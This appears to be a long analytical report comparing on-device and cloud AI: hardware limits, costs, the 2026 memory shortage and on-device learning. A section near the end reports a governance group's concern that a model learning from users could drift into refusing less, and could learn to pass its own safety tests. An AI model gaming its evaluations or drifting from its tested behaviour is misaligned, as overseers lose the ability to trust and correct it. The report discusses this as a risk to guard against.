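Apple has designed a model that reads from flash less often. AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple developed with Google and announced in 2026, has 20 billion parameters and keeps them all in flash. At 4 bits they would take up 10 GB of a phone's 12 GB of memory. An ordinary mixture of experts picks new experts for each token, which would require constant reading from flash. Apple's model picks a set when it receives the prompt, loads it into memory, and changes it only occasionally while it writes. A large share of the experts stay in memory permanently,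 which cuts the loading further. Depending on the task, the model uses between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time, or at most 2 GB at 4 bits.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the design as more efficient than an ordinary mixture of experts and as using much less working memory. Apple has published no speed or energy figures for it, but it has published quality scores for speech. Listeners rated the model's voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's previous system, and preferred its dictation 44.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the old one. The model used only 1 billion parameters for each task.

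Apple's design is less flexible because it keeps the same selection of experts for a while, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts can change its selection from one word to the next. This probably matters little for dictation and more for long reasoning across several subjects. Apple sends complex reasoning and agent tasks to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

Researchers have run larger models on phones than Apple has. Zou and colleagues mention a system, PowerInfer2, that ran a 47-billion-parameter model on a phone at 11.68 tokens a second. A dense model of that size would have to read 23.5 GB per token, and no phone could do that about twelve times a second, so the system must have skipped most of the parameters for each token.

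### Faster memory, and memory that computes

Other remedies need new chips. Data-centre accelerators get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A single stack of a recent type supplies more than 1,000 GB a second, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Soatto's essay for the venture firm Lux Capital. With one such stack, a phone could in principle run a dense 67-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second.

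Soatto puts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about ten times the price of ordinary memory. For a phone, power is a harder problem than price. Moving one bit out of memory takes roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so reading 1,000 GB every second takes about 32 watts, not counting the processor's arithmetic. The iPhone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test got hot at an average of about 4 watts. Stacking memory chips shortens the wires and saves some energy per bit, but a phone would need roughly a tenfold saving to sustain that bandwidth.

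Designers can also put memory on the processor itself, where reading it is fastest and takes the least energy. But Soatto estimates that a single gigabyte, with its control circuits, takes 400 square millimetres of silicon, about half the size of a large Nvidia chip. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would need four times that area. Groq, which built data-centre chips this way, fitted 230 MB on each, so a 70-billion-parameter model needed hundreds of them.

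Computing inside memory would avoid most of the traffic, because the circuits that store the parameters would also do the multiplication and only the results would have to travel. In September 2026 a team led from Eindhoven University of Technology presented a prototype that combines ordinary processors with accelerators of this general kind. IO+'s *New chip brings powerful AI right to your device* (2026) reports that the team tested real chips under realistic AI workloads instead of using simulations. The article gives no results for language models, which are much larger than the networks that chips of this type usually run. The project began in 2022, and a phone maker would need several more years to turn a prototype into a product.

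Separate AI coprocessors are already on sale. Tummalapalli and colleagues attached one, the Hailo-10H, to a Raspberry Pi. It is rated at 40 trillion operations a second, the figure Microsoft requires for a Copilot+ PC, but it generated only 6.9 tokens a second because the memory on its small circuit board is slow. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes more than a minute, which would suit a summary written in the background. The chip's speed barely changed over 20 runs, and it never overheated.

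The researchers measured less than 2 watts for the whole system while it was working and think it could run on a small battery pack. That figure looks too low, because they list the Raspberry Pi's idle power as about 3.5 watts and had no sensor on the supply to the AI chip. The steady speed is better evidence for coprocessors than the low power reading.

### The 20-watt brain

Maunder's comparison with the human brain shows that physics does not require hundreds of watts for reasoning, seeing or holding a conversation, because a brain can do all three on 20 watts. Today's chips must therefore be far from the physical limit.

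The comparison with the brain doesn't tell engineers what to build. The brain stores what it knows in the same connections between cells that do its computing, so it doesn't have to fetch billions of parameters from separate memory before each word. Chipmakers keep memory and processors apart partly because they make the two in different ways. They have known about the brain's arrangement for decades but haven't managed to copy it at scale.

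Maunder's 800-watt computer draws 40 times as much power as a brain. At the rate of improvement Tunguz gives for graphics chips, closing that gap would take about 14 years, and the computer would still do only what it does today, which is far less than the best models can do. Better models could shorten the wait, but the comparison with the brain gives no way to estimate by how much, so it doesn't give a date.

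The human brain uses about 20 watts, which would be too much for a phone. That much power would empty an iPhone's battery in about 40 minutes and overheat the case well before that. A machine that did as much as the brain on the same power could be a laptop, but a phone would need to be several times more efficient or do less.

On small tasks, phones already use less energy than people do. Someone might take 15 minutes to read a 3,000-word email thread and write a 150-word summary, and their brain would use about 18,000 joules in that time. At the speed and power in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, an iPhone would take about seven seconds to read the thread and eight to write the summary, using around 60 joules. The person would probably write a better summary. The brain's advantage is how much it can do on 20 watts, which a comparison of watts alone leaves out.

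Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more directly, by keeping memory next to the circuits that compute or by doing work only when a signal arrives. Their results on language models are promising, but the models tested have been small. In 2024 IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 of its NorthPole chips, which together produced more than 28,000 tokens a second using 672 watts. That is about 0.02 joules per token, several times less than the phones needed for a model half the size. But each NorthPole chip holds only 224 MB, so IBM needed 16 of them for a model that fits on one phone. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model to Intel's Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed of a small graphics chip using half the energy. Their model had 370 million parameters, a quarter as many as the one in the phone tests.

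## The cost of shared chips against a chip for every user

IBM's 16 NorthPole chips together generated more than 28,000 tokens a second, while a person reading at an ordinary pace reads about seven. A data centre shares a chip's capacity among thousands of people. A laptop owner pays for a whole chip and uses it for AI for perhaps a few minutes a day, which makes each answer expensive. But most people buy their laptop for other reasons, so they wouldn't count the chip's whole price as a cost of AI.

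### Why sharing makes a token cheaper

One saving comes from batching, because a single reading of the model's parameters serves every user in the batch. In an appendix to their study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests on an Nvidia B200 from 1 to 64, and the energy per answer from Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Accuracy per joule rose 11.8-fold for that model, 11.2-fold for Qwen3-14B and 19.7-fold for GPT-OSS-120B.

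The chip drew only 3.5 times as much power when handling 64 requests at once as when handling one (883 watts compared with 255). Each answer from Qwen3-8B took about a twelfth as much energy, so the chip must have finished answers about 41 times as fast. Each user waited about 1.6 times as long as they would have alone.

In the study's main results, which leave out the effect of batching, the B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max. When the B200 handles 64 requests at once and the Mac handles one, the gap grows to about 28-fold for Qwen3-8B and 31-fold for GPT-OSS-120B. A Mac could in principle batch requests from several of its owner's apps, but the researchers left that for later work. Phones do much better than Macs on energy. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits got about as much accuracy per joule as the fully shared B200 did with Qwen3-8B, a model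 twice the size.

Idle time matters more than electricity, because a chip costs its owner the same whether or not anyone is using it. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) rented Nvidia H100s at Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour per chip and sent them requests at different rates. The cost of a token is the hourly price divided by the number of tokens written in an hour. With Llama 3.1 8B, a million written tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten, and $0.31 at full capacity. For another model, tokens cost 36 times as much on the least busy chip as on the busiest. Mixtral, which needed two H100s, cost $15.25 per million written tokens at one request a second, slightly more than Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far better model.

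About 2,900 people, each asking thirty questions a day, evenly spread, would produce one request a second. An H100 at full load could serve about 70,000 such people, and the rent would come to about 87 cents per person per year. Real users mostly ask during the day, which raises the cost, but providers can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, which AI companies sell at about half price. Patil also switched off the caching that lets a server reuse its work on repeated prompts, so a real service could be cheaper.

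### The same model on a laptop and in the cloud

GPT-OSS-120B is convenient for a direct comparison because it runs on a good laptop and many cloud companies sell access to it. According to Hugging Face, it was the best open model for a 128 GB laptop in October 2025, and a newer one had replaced it by May 2026. But the arithmetic would be much the same for any model with a similar number of active parameters.

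Suppose each job involves reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, as when an agent reads a long report and writes a page about it. The laptop is a 16-inch MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, which costs about $5,099 according to Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026). Suppose it lasts four years and draws 150 watts while working, close to the stated maximum for the M4 Max. Electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate used in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025).

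oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8*, a page of test results for a program that runs models on Macs, shows this laptop reading 1,658 tokens a second and writing 71 at this length. Each job therefore takes 19 seconds, and the laptop processes 1.7 million tokens an hour, most of them read rather than written. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* lists 20 cloud providers, and the most common price is 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. The table gives the cost of a million tokens with the same mix of reading and writing.

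| Arrangement | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Laptop, one hour a day | $2.06 |
| Laptop, all day, one job at a time | $0.10 |
| Laptop, all day, four jobs at once | About $0.07 |
| Cloud, cheapest provider | $0.04 |
| Cloud, commonest price | $0.20 |
| Cloud, dearest provider | $0.39 |
| Provider's own cost on a full B200 | $0.01 |

The laptop costs ten times the most common cloud price if it is used for an hour a day. That is heavy use for one person, since an hour covers about 190 of these jobs. Thirty jobs a day would take the laptop less than ten minutes, and in the cloud they would cost about 5 cents a day, or $79 over the four years.

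The laptop costs less than the most common cloud price if it is busy for more than about 11 hours a day, every day, as it would be with agents that work around the clock. It still costs more than the cheaper providers, one of which charges the equivalent of 7 cents per million tokens and generates text nearly three times as fast as the laptop. Running several jobs at once helps the laptop only a little. In a later test from oMLX, four simultaneous jobs raised its total speed from 85 tokens a second to 154, or 1.8 times. The test used short prompts, and the last laptop row in the table is based on the assumption that longer ones would give the same gain.

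The laptop slows down on long jobs, which agents tend to have. Its writing speed falls to 22.5 tokens a second with 64,000 tokens of context and to 14 with 128,000. With 128,000 tokens, the owner waits more than four minutes for the first word.

The last row of the table comes from SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* (2026), which measures how many tokens a server chip produces while giving each user 50 a second. It assumes the chip is never idle and includes no profit, so no provider could sell at that price for long. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives the same cost for AMD's rival chip. Still, the most common price is almost twenty times that cost, which leaves a lot of room for price cuts. Benedict Evans (2026), an independent technology analyst, expects them. He thinks AI models are becoming a commodity, and that companies will sell spare capacity at marginal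 cost once supply catches up with demand. If prices got anywhere near SemiAnalysis' figure, the laptop couldn't compete even if it were free, because its electricity alone costs 1.3 cents per million tokens.

### When the buyer already owns the device

The table includes the full price of the laptop, which overstates the cost of AI for anyone who needed a laptop anyway. If the buyer would otherwise have bought a $3,199 MacBook Pro, AI accounts for only the other $1,900, and the cost at an hour of use a day drops from $2.06 to 78 cents per million tokens. If the buyer wanted the more expensive machine for editing video, AI adds only 1.3 cents of electricity per million tokens, less than a third of the cheapest cloud price. The same is true for anyone who already owns the laptop and is deciding where to send a request. The case for devices is much stronger in that decision than in choosing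 a computer, and people make it far more often.

The software developer is always in the second situation. Writing about Google's new Android features, Evans noted that a company has no marginal cost if its "users bring their own compute". If a free app has a million users who each ask thirty questions a day, serving them with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost the developer about $870,000 a year on full chips, by Patil's figures, and several times that on half-empty ones. If the users' phones run the model instead, the developer pays nothing for computing. Each user pays about 16 cents a year for electricity, based on the 350 joules an iPhone used per answer from a 4-billion-parameter model.

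Developers can run AI on a phone only if it is powerful enough, and most Android phones in use are not. Until people replace them, a developer who wants to reach everybody has to keep a server version as well.

Running AI on a phone is nearly free if it uses memory the owner would have bought anyway, but poor value if the owner has to buy more memory for it. If the extra memory adds $50 to the phone's price, for example, the same money would pay for 57 years of answers from a shared H100 at 87 cents a year.

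### Businesses that run agents all day

Tom Mainelli, who runs device research at the market researcher IDC, writes in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026) that the case for doing inference on the PC "is mostly about money". Agents that run all day in the background of ordinary work use tokens constantly, and he thinks companies won't be able to keep paying cloud rates for all of them. He was writing about RTX Spark, Nvidia's new platform for Windows PCs.

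Agent bills can be alarming. Evans cites a screenshot from Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI employee who created the agent program OpenClaw, showing a notional $1.3 million of tokens in 30 days. But Mainelli's argument depends on which cloud rates a company pays. Patil gives list prices per million written tokens of $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the most common price for GPT-OSS-120B is 60 cents. A company that moves its agents from Claude to an open model on its employees' laptops saves a great deal, but it would save nearly as much by renting the same model in the cloud. Most of the saving comes from switching models, as do the simulated savings from routing easy requests to small models.

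Mainelli's other argument is about control and doesn't depend on cloud prices. Nvidia and Microsoft have added a layer to Windows that lets an administrator specify what an agent may access, keep sensitive requests on the machine, and strip identifying details from anything sent to the cloud. He says IT departments won't allow agents on company computers without something like this, though he notes that nobody has yet shown that it works as advertised.

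He is frank about the obstacles. The best models are available only through cloud subscriptions, and none of the companies that make them has offered a plan in which some of the work runs on the customer's PC. Microsoft's previous attempt, the Copilot+ PC, disappointed because few developers wrote software for its AI chip. He expected the first buyers of fully equipped RTX Spark machines to be mostly developers and creative professionals. When preorders opened in October, prices ran from $2,599 for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra to $3,799 for a Dell XPS 16, according to Hunt (2026), in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*

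A company can also buy one chip for its staff to share. Nvidia's gaming cards are quite good at this. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested three of them with up to 256 requests at a time and put the total cost, including hardware, at 2 to 9 cents per million tokens. A card pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, but at 1 million it would save only a thirtieth as much and could take nearly ten years.

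Other studies of company-owned or rented hardware seem to disagree because the machines were not equally busy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that models cost 2 to 26 times less to run on an owned server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips than through a cloud service. Putting the MMLU Pro exam to Qwen3-235B cost $6.85 on the server and $92.07 in the cloud. But the exam has 12,000 questions, which keeps a server busier than most offices would. For GPT-OSS-120B, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* assumes $30,000 of hardware that produces 139 million tokens a month. Over four years, that hardware costs about $4.50 per million tokens before electricity, more than seven times the most common cloud price for output tokens.

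*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) looked at a single rented A100, an older data-centre chip. The company renting it would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match a cloud price of 60 cents per million, but the chip produced 288 million.

### Privacy, connections and delay

Some buyers have reasons to accept a worse price. Knoop and Holtmann wrote for small firms that are uneasy about sending customers' data to an outside company, or that must comply with European privacy law or American rules on medical records. The cost per token may not matter much to such a firm. The $5,099 laptop costs $3.49 a day over four years, far less than the salary of the lawyer or doctor using it.

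Data centres can also sell some privacy. OpenRouter can send business customers' requests for GPT-OSS-120B only to servers in Europe, at 15 and 60 cents, which is also the most common price elsewhere. That is enough for a firm that only cares where its data goes, but not for one whose clients forbid any third party from seeing it.

AI has to run on the device when there is no connection. Delay is a weaker reason to use a device than people tend to assume, at least with large models. Most of the providers on OpenRouter begin to answer in 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, including the trip over the network, while the M5 Max laptop took 1.1 seconds to start answering a 1,000-token prompt. Local computing responds faster when the model is small and the input is continuous, as with live translation, a camera feed, or a robot's movements.

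### The memory shortage of 2026

A chip for every user also means memory for every user, and memory is in short supply because data centres are buying so much of it. Their purchases reduce the supply for phones and PCs by more than the number of gigabytes they buy, because HBM, the stacked memory used with data-centre AI chips, uses far more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory. The vertical holes that connect the layers, and the wiring around them, take up area that could store data, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. Micron, one of the three big memory makers, told investors in 2024 that the then-current type of HBM needed about three times as much wafer area per byte as DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers, and that it expected the ratio to rise. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, puts it at four, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research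 institution!* (2026).

By Micron's ratio, the 192 GB of HBM in one B200 takes up as much silicon as 576 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 48 phones with 12 GB each. But at the speed in SemiAnalysis' test, one B200 generates text for about 100 people at once, so each needs the equivalent of less than 6 GB of ordinary memory. On a laptop, GPT-OSS-120B takes up about 60 GB for one person. A rise in memory prices therefore raises the cost per user more for personal chips than for shared ones, even though HBM uses three times as much silicon per gigabyte.

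DRAM, the type of memory that includes both HBM and LPDDR, has become much more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price per gigabyte must therefore have been about four and a half times what it was a year earlier. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks memory prices, expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter and prices for flash storage 15–20%.

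*記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports from the same TrendForce survey that phone makers are getting less memory. Their supply stays tight even as they make fewer phones, because memory companies earn more from server memory. AI agents add to demand for server memory because they need ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Higher prices are hurting laptop sales, but PC makers are still buying all the memory they can because they expect tight supply in 2027, when TrendForce thinks supply may shrink. Some PC makers are considering an older type of graphics memory to save money.

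Specifications get worse as well. In late 2025 TrendForce expected the cheapest phones to go back to 4 GB of memory in 2026. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would fill that and leave nothing for the operating system. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list higher memory prices among the things that could slow the arrival of larger models on local machines.

Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. In November, TrendForce predicted price rises of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. Together, these rises would make memory 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, and neither firm predicts a fall.

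Han (2026) gives a gloomier forecast in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, citing unnamed industry sources who expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with shipments that were still growing in the summer, and the forecast may refer only to the supply left for other buyers after data centres have taken theirs. Patel's forecast in March that phone sales could drop from 1.4 billion to 800 million this year looks too pessimistic, since Amon estimates a fall of 20%.

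Cloud companies are paying the higher memory prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rises by half. These estimates imply that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% in 2027, so the 68% figure may be too high. Unlike a phone buyer, a cloud company can spread the cost of each gigabyte over many customers.

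The shortage will also keep limiting devices for some time after it ends. People commonly keep a phone for three or four years, so one sold with too little memory in 2027 may still be in use in 2030 or 2031, and developers will have to allow for it.

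## Learning on the device

People might accept a weaker model on their phone if it had learned their habits and preferences. It could draft replies in their style, or keep track of which restaurants they had rejected. A household robot could learn where its owner keeps the mugs.

Learning on a device can mean four things. Software can save notes about the owner and look them up later. It can train an adapter, a small add-on to a model that otherwise stays fixed. It can keep adjusting the model's parameters while the model runs, which researchers call test-time training. Many devices can also train separately and pool the results, which is called federated learning.

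### Saving notes and looking them up

The software stores messages, past answers and facts about the owner as text. When a request arrives, it finds the few most relevant records and adds them to the prompt. Claude remembers its users this way, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*. The article compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

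Retrieval, which means looking up relevant records and adding them to the prompt, works well for such a simple method. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports results on LaMP, a benchmark of how well a model uses a person's past activity. Adding the four most similar records to the prompt raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.6% to 27.8% at tagging movies as the user would, and from 25.6% to 54.2% at sorting news articles. The main drawback is a longer prompt, which the phone has to process every time.

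*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model can probably only recombine ideas it already has when it learns from text in its prompt, but could gain new ones if its parameters are changed. If so, notes in the prompt are enough to teach a model its owner's preferences, but not a skill it lacks.

### Training an adapter

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of parameters. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that for an input x the output becomes:

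output = Wx + BAx

The inner dimension of B and A is called the rank. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds 4.2 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold about 33,000, less than 1% as many. In each training step, the software runs an example through the model, compares the prediction with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each number in B and A contributed to the error. It then adjusts those numbers slightly. After training, it can keep B and A in a separate file or add BA to W permanently.

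Geyko and colleagues trained adapters in two stages. A server first trained a "task adapter" on many people's records, to teach the model the type of task, and merged it into the model. An iPhone 17 Pro then trained a personal adapter on one user's records. Training on 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a charge. Training on movie tags, where the typical user had only 36 records, took about three minutes.

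The personal adapters raised accuracy at movie tagging from 36.6% to 48.6%, and adapters from a server did about as well (48.8%). But these figures weight every test question equally, so people with long histories dominate them. The average user gained only 2.7 points. In a test on a server, giving each user an adapter trained on somebody else's history added about one point, so most of the gain came from the user's own records. Movie tagging was the most favourable of the seven tasks. Personal adapters improved news sorting and headline writing by less than one point.

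Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two recent OnePlus phones, doing most of the arithmetic on the neural processor. One "nightly update" of 1.48 million tokens took between 7.8 and 9 hours, with an external cooler attached to the phone. On questions from the following day, the phone's adapter got 58.9% right and one trained the same way on a desktop graphics card got 61.7%, a gap that could be due to chance.

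Cameras and robots could use a version of the idea that needs less computation. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) describes running the fixed part of a vision model on a small Hailo-8L chip and training only the part on top of it. This suits a device whose vision model already works well but has to learn new labels for what it detects.

### Updating the model while it runs

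Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, treat reading as a form of training. Their model reads a text in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. Within each block it predicts every next token and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. After block i, the software updates the parameters W:

W(i) = W(i−1) − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over block i)

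Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the gradient is the direction that would increase the error fastest. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens, and older tokens influence it only through their effect on the parameters.

An ordinary model gains little from being updated this way. Tandon and colleagues therefore included the updates in the original training to find starting parameters that would work well after updating. To protect what the model had already learned, they updated only the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the model, and gave each block there a second feed-forward layer that the updates don't change.

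Their 3-billion-parameter model used long texts as well as a model that looks back at every earlier token, and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. The method would suit a phone because the time per token stays constant and the memory cache doesn't keep growing, but the researchers timed it on an H100, not a phone. The model also starts each new text from the same parameters, so the method helps it get through one long document but doesn't let it build up years of experience with an owner.

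### Pooling what many devices learn

In federated learning, a server sends the current adapter to a group of devices. Each device trains it on its own data, which stays on the device, and returns the changed adapter. The server averages the returned adapters and starts another round.

*EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested federated learning on Android phones and small Nvidia computers, with ten of 100 participants picked at random for each round. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, scored 63.2% before training. It scored 72.0% when participants trained alone, 77.7% with federated learning, and 80.2% when trained on all the data in one place.

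The standard federated learning method took 32 hours and 32 GB of network traffic to reach 78% on those questions. A variant called split learning took about an hour, because each phone ran only the first layer of the model and a server did the rest. With a larger model of 1 billion parameters, every method except split learning ran out of memory. The researchers left out iPhones because iOS shuts down long training jobs running in the background.

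Keeping the raw data on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy either. Geyko and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed people's data from the gradients or intermediate results their devices sent to the server.

### Memory, heat and the operating system

Training a model takes far more memory than using it to answer questions. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters when training at 16 bits. A 3-billion-parameter model would therefore need 48 GB, while phones have between 4 and 16 GB. This is why *Just Talk Once* (2026), another study of pooled training on edge devices, trained all of a model's parameters only when the model had fewer than 1 billion.

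An adapter avoids most of this memory use because it has few parameters, and each parameter in training needs a gradient and two further values for the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts it). The phone also has to store the activations, which are each layer's intermediate results, until it works backwards through the model. Geyko and colleagues discarded most of the activations and recomputed them when needed. This let the phone train on 1,024 tokens per example with 4.1 GB of memory, whereas without it iOS shut the app down at 512 tokens. One app could use only about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB, which ruled out training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of useful length.

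Adapters reduce computation much less than they reduce memory use, because the error signal still has to pass back through every fixed layer. The fixed model took about 93% of the time in each training step.

Low precision also makes learning harder. Communications of the ACM's *Edge AI Devices Eye Lifetime Learning* reported on a project that reviewed 22 prototype chips for lifelong learning and found none with all the necessary features. The project's leader said that the 4-bit and 8-bit models on today's devices are too coarse to learn new examples. Geyko and colleagues got around this by leaving the 4-bit parameters fixed and putting all the learning in the adapter. That doesn't work for every model. Zheng and colleagues found that storing Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits produced useless gradients, because some of its layers pass a running state from token to token, and rounding errors carry over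 with it. They had to store those layers at 16 bits and most others at 8.

Heat cut the iPhone's training speed by about half, from 166 tokens a second to between 83 and 89, where it settled. Half of that drop came in the first six minutes. Pausing to cool down did not help, and a three-second rest after each step cut the work done per hour by more than a fifth. Without its cooler, one of the OnePlus phones also trained at about half speed and paused 81 times in a little over three hours.

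Some of the obstacles result only from neglect. Apple's MLX, the software that Geyko and colleagues used, contained a fast routine for the backward half of training, but nothing called it and it gave wrong results. After they repaired it, training an adapter took about a third less time and energy. Nine of the ten other software packages they checked had no such routine. On their phone, iOS also gave background apps no lasting access to the graphics processor, so the training app had to stay open with the screen on.

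### Too few examples, and few with answers

Most people have given their phones little data to learn from. In the movie-tagging test, users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17.

Those records also included the correct answers, because the users had chosen the tags themselves. A sent message also shows what the phone's owner would write. Much of what happens on a phone is harder to learn from. Someone who ignores a notification may not have wanted it, or may have been driving. Test-time training doesn't need answers, but it teaches a model to predict text, which isn't the same as teaching it what its owner wants.

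### Forgetting

Training a neural network on something new tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting for simple facts. They trained twenty invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled, into Qwen3-4B one after another. Each fact had its own adapter, which they merged into the model before starting the next.

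After the model had been trained on twenty facts in turn, it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly if its training had repeated a single statement of each fact. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model reached 91%, under somewhat more generous marking, when the relevant fact was written into its prompt. For plain facts, then, saved notes work much better than training.

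Whether the model kept a fact depended on how the researchers taught it later facts. Using varied examples to teach ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by 38 points, while using varied examples to teach the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. The forgetting was also incomplete, because even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the statement a higher probability than it had before training.

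Claude Sonnet 5, which runs in a data centre, wrote the varied examples. A phone would have to either write them with its own small model, which would probably do it less well, or send its owner's facts to a server, which would defeat much of the purpose of learning on the device.

The best-known remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. Phones have plenty of storage for old examples, but rehearsing them takes time and energy. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger language models forget more, so small models may have an advantage.

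### Checking and undoing a changed model

Today a company that releases a model can assume that every customer has the version it tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails once models learn from their users. In one example, a coding assistant refuses to help with attacks on software. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, though nobody intended to weaken it. An owner can delete a saved note that causes trouble, but engineers have no reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a model's parameters.

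A model that changes after release loses its certification, because safety reviews, benchmark results and customers' own tests all apply to one exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of computing time, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the file its maker released.

A separate adapter makes the problem easier, because deleting it restores the original model, though it also erases everything else the adapter had learned. The phone's maker can't test a million different models itself, but it could have every phone run the same tests after each update and discard an adapter that failed. The Oxford group suggests something similar, with limits on how far a model may drift before somebody has to test it again. It worries that a model which keeps learning may learn to pass the tests, so the phone would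 have to keep the tests out of the model's training data.

### One night's training

We can use the speed and energy figures that Geyko and colleagues measured to estimate roughly how much a phone could learn while its owner sleeps.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 17 Pro, plugged in for 7 hours |
| Model | 3 billion parameters at 4 bits, with a rank-8 adapter |
| New examples from the day | 100 |
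| Older examples for rehearsal | 900 |
| Length of each example | 500 tokens, including related records |
| Passes over the examples | 3 |
| Speed when hot | 0.0112 seconds per token |
| Energy | 0.04 joules per token |
| Electricity | 15 cents per kilowatt-hour |

The phone has to process 1,000 × 500 × 3 = 1.5 million tokens. That takes 4 hours and 40 minutes and uses 60,000 joules, slightly more than a full battery holds, so the phone has to stay on the charger. The electricity costs only a quarter of a cent, or about 90 cents a year for daily runs. Without rehearsal, the job would take 28 minutes.

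In seven hours the phone could process about 1,500 examples. An owner who produced 100 a day would reach that number in 15 days. After that, the phone could rehearse only some of the old examples and would risk forgetting the others.

The assumed speed is the part of the estimate most likely to be wrong. Without a cooler, the OnePlus phone trained at 27 tokens a second, though with a larger model and a more elaborate adapter. At that rate, the same job would take more than 15 hours. The estimate also assumes that the owner leaves the training app open all night, or that Apple changes its rules. Judging by the LaMP results, many owners would notice little improvement even if the training finished overnight.

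### Where the learning should happen

The case for training on the device is strongest for private data and personal habits. Nobody else benefits from a model trained on how one person signs off emails, and the messages used to train it are among the most sensitive data people have. Training on the device is also cheaper because its owner has already paid for the chip. If a rented H100 could do the training in the estimate 300 times as fast as the phone, it would still cost about 11 cents a night, or $40 a year, at the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid. Training monthly would reduce the server's bill, but the phone could also train monthly.

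But saved notes also keep private data on the device, and they help most people more than a personal adapter does. On the LaMP benchmark, retrieval added 14 points at movie tagging and 29 at news sorting. In separate tests, on a model that already had a task adapter and one retrieved record, personal adapters added 3 points at movie tagging and 1 at news sorting for the average user.

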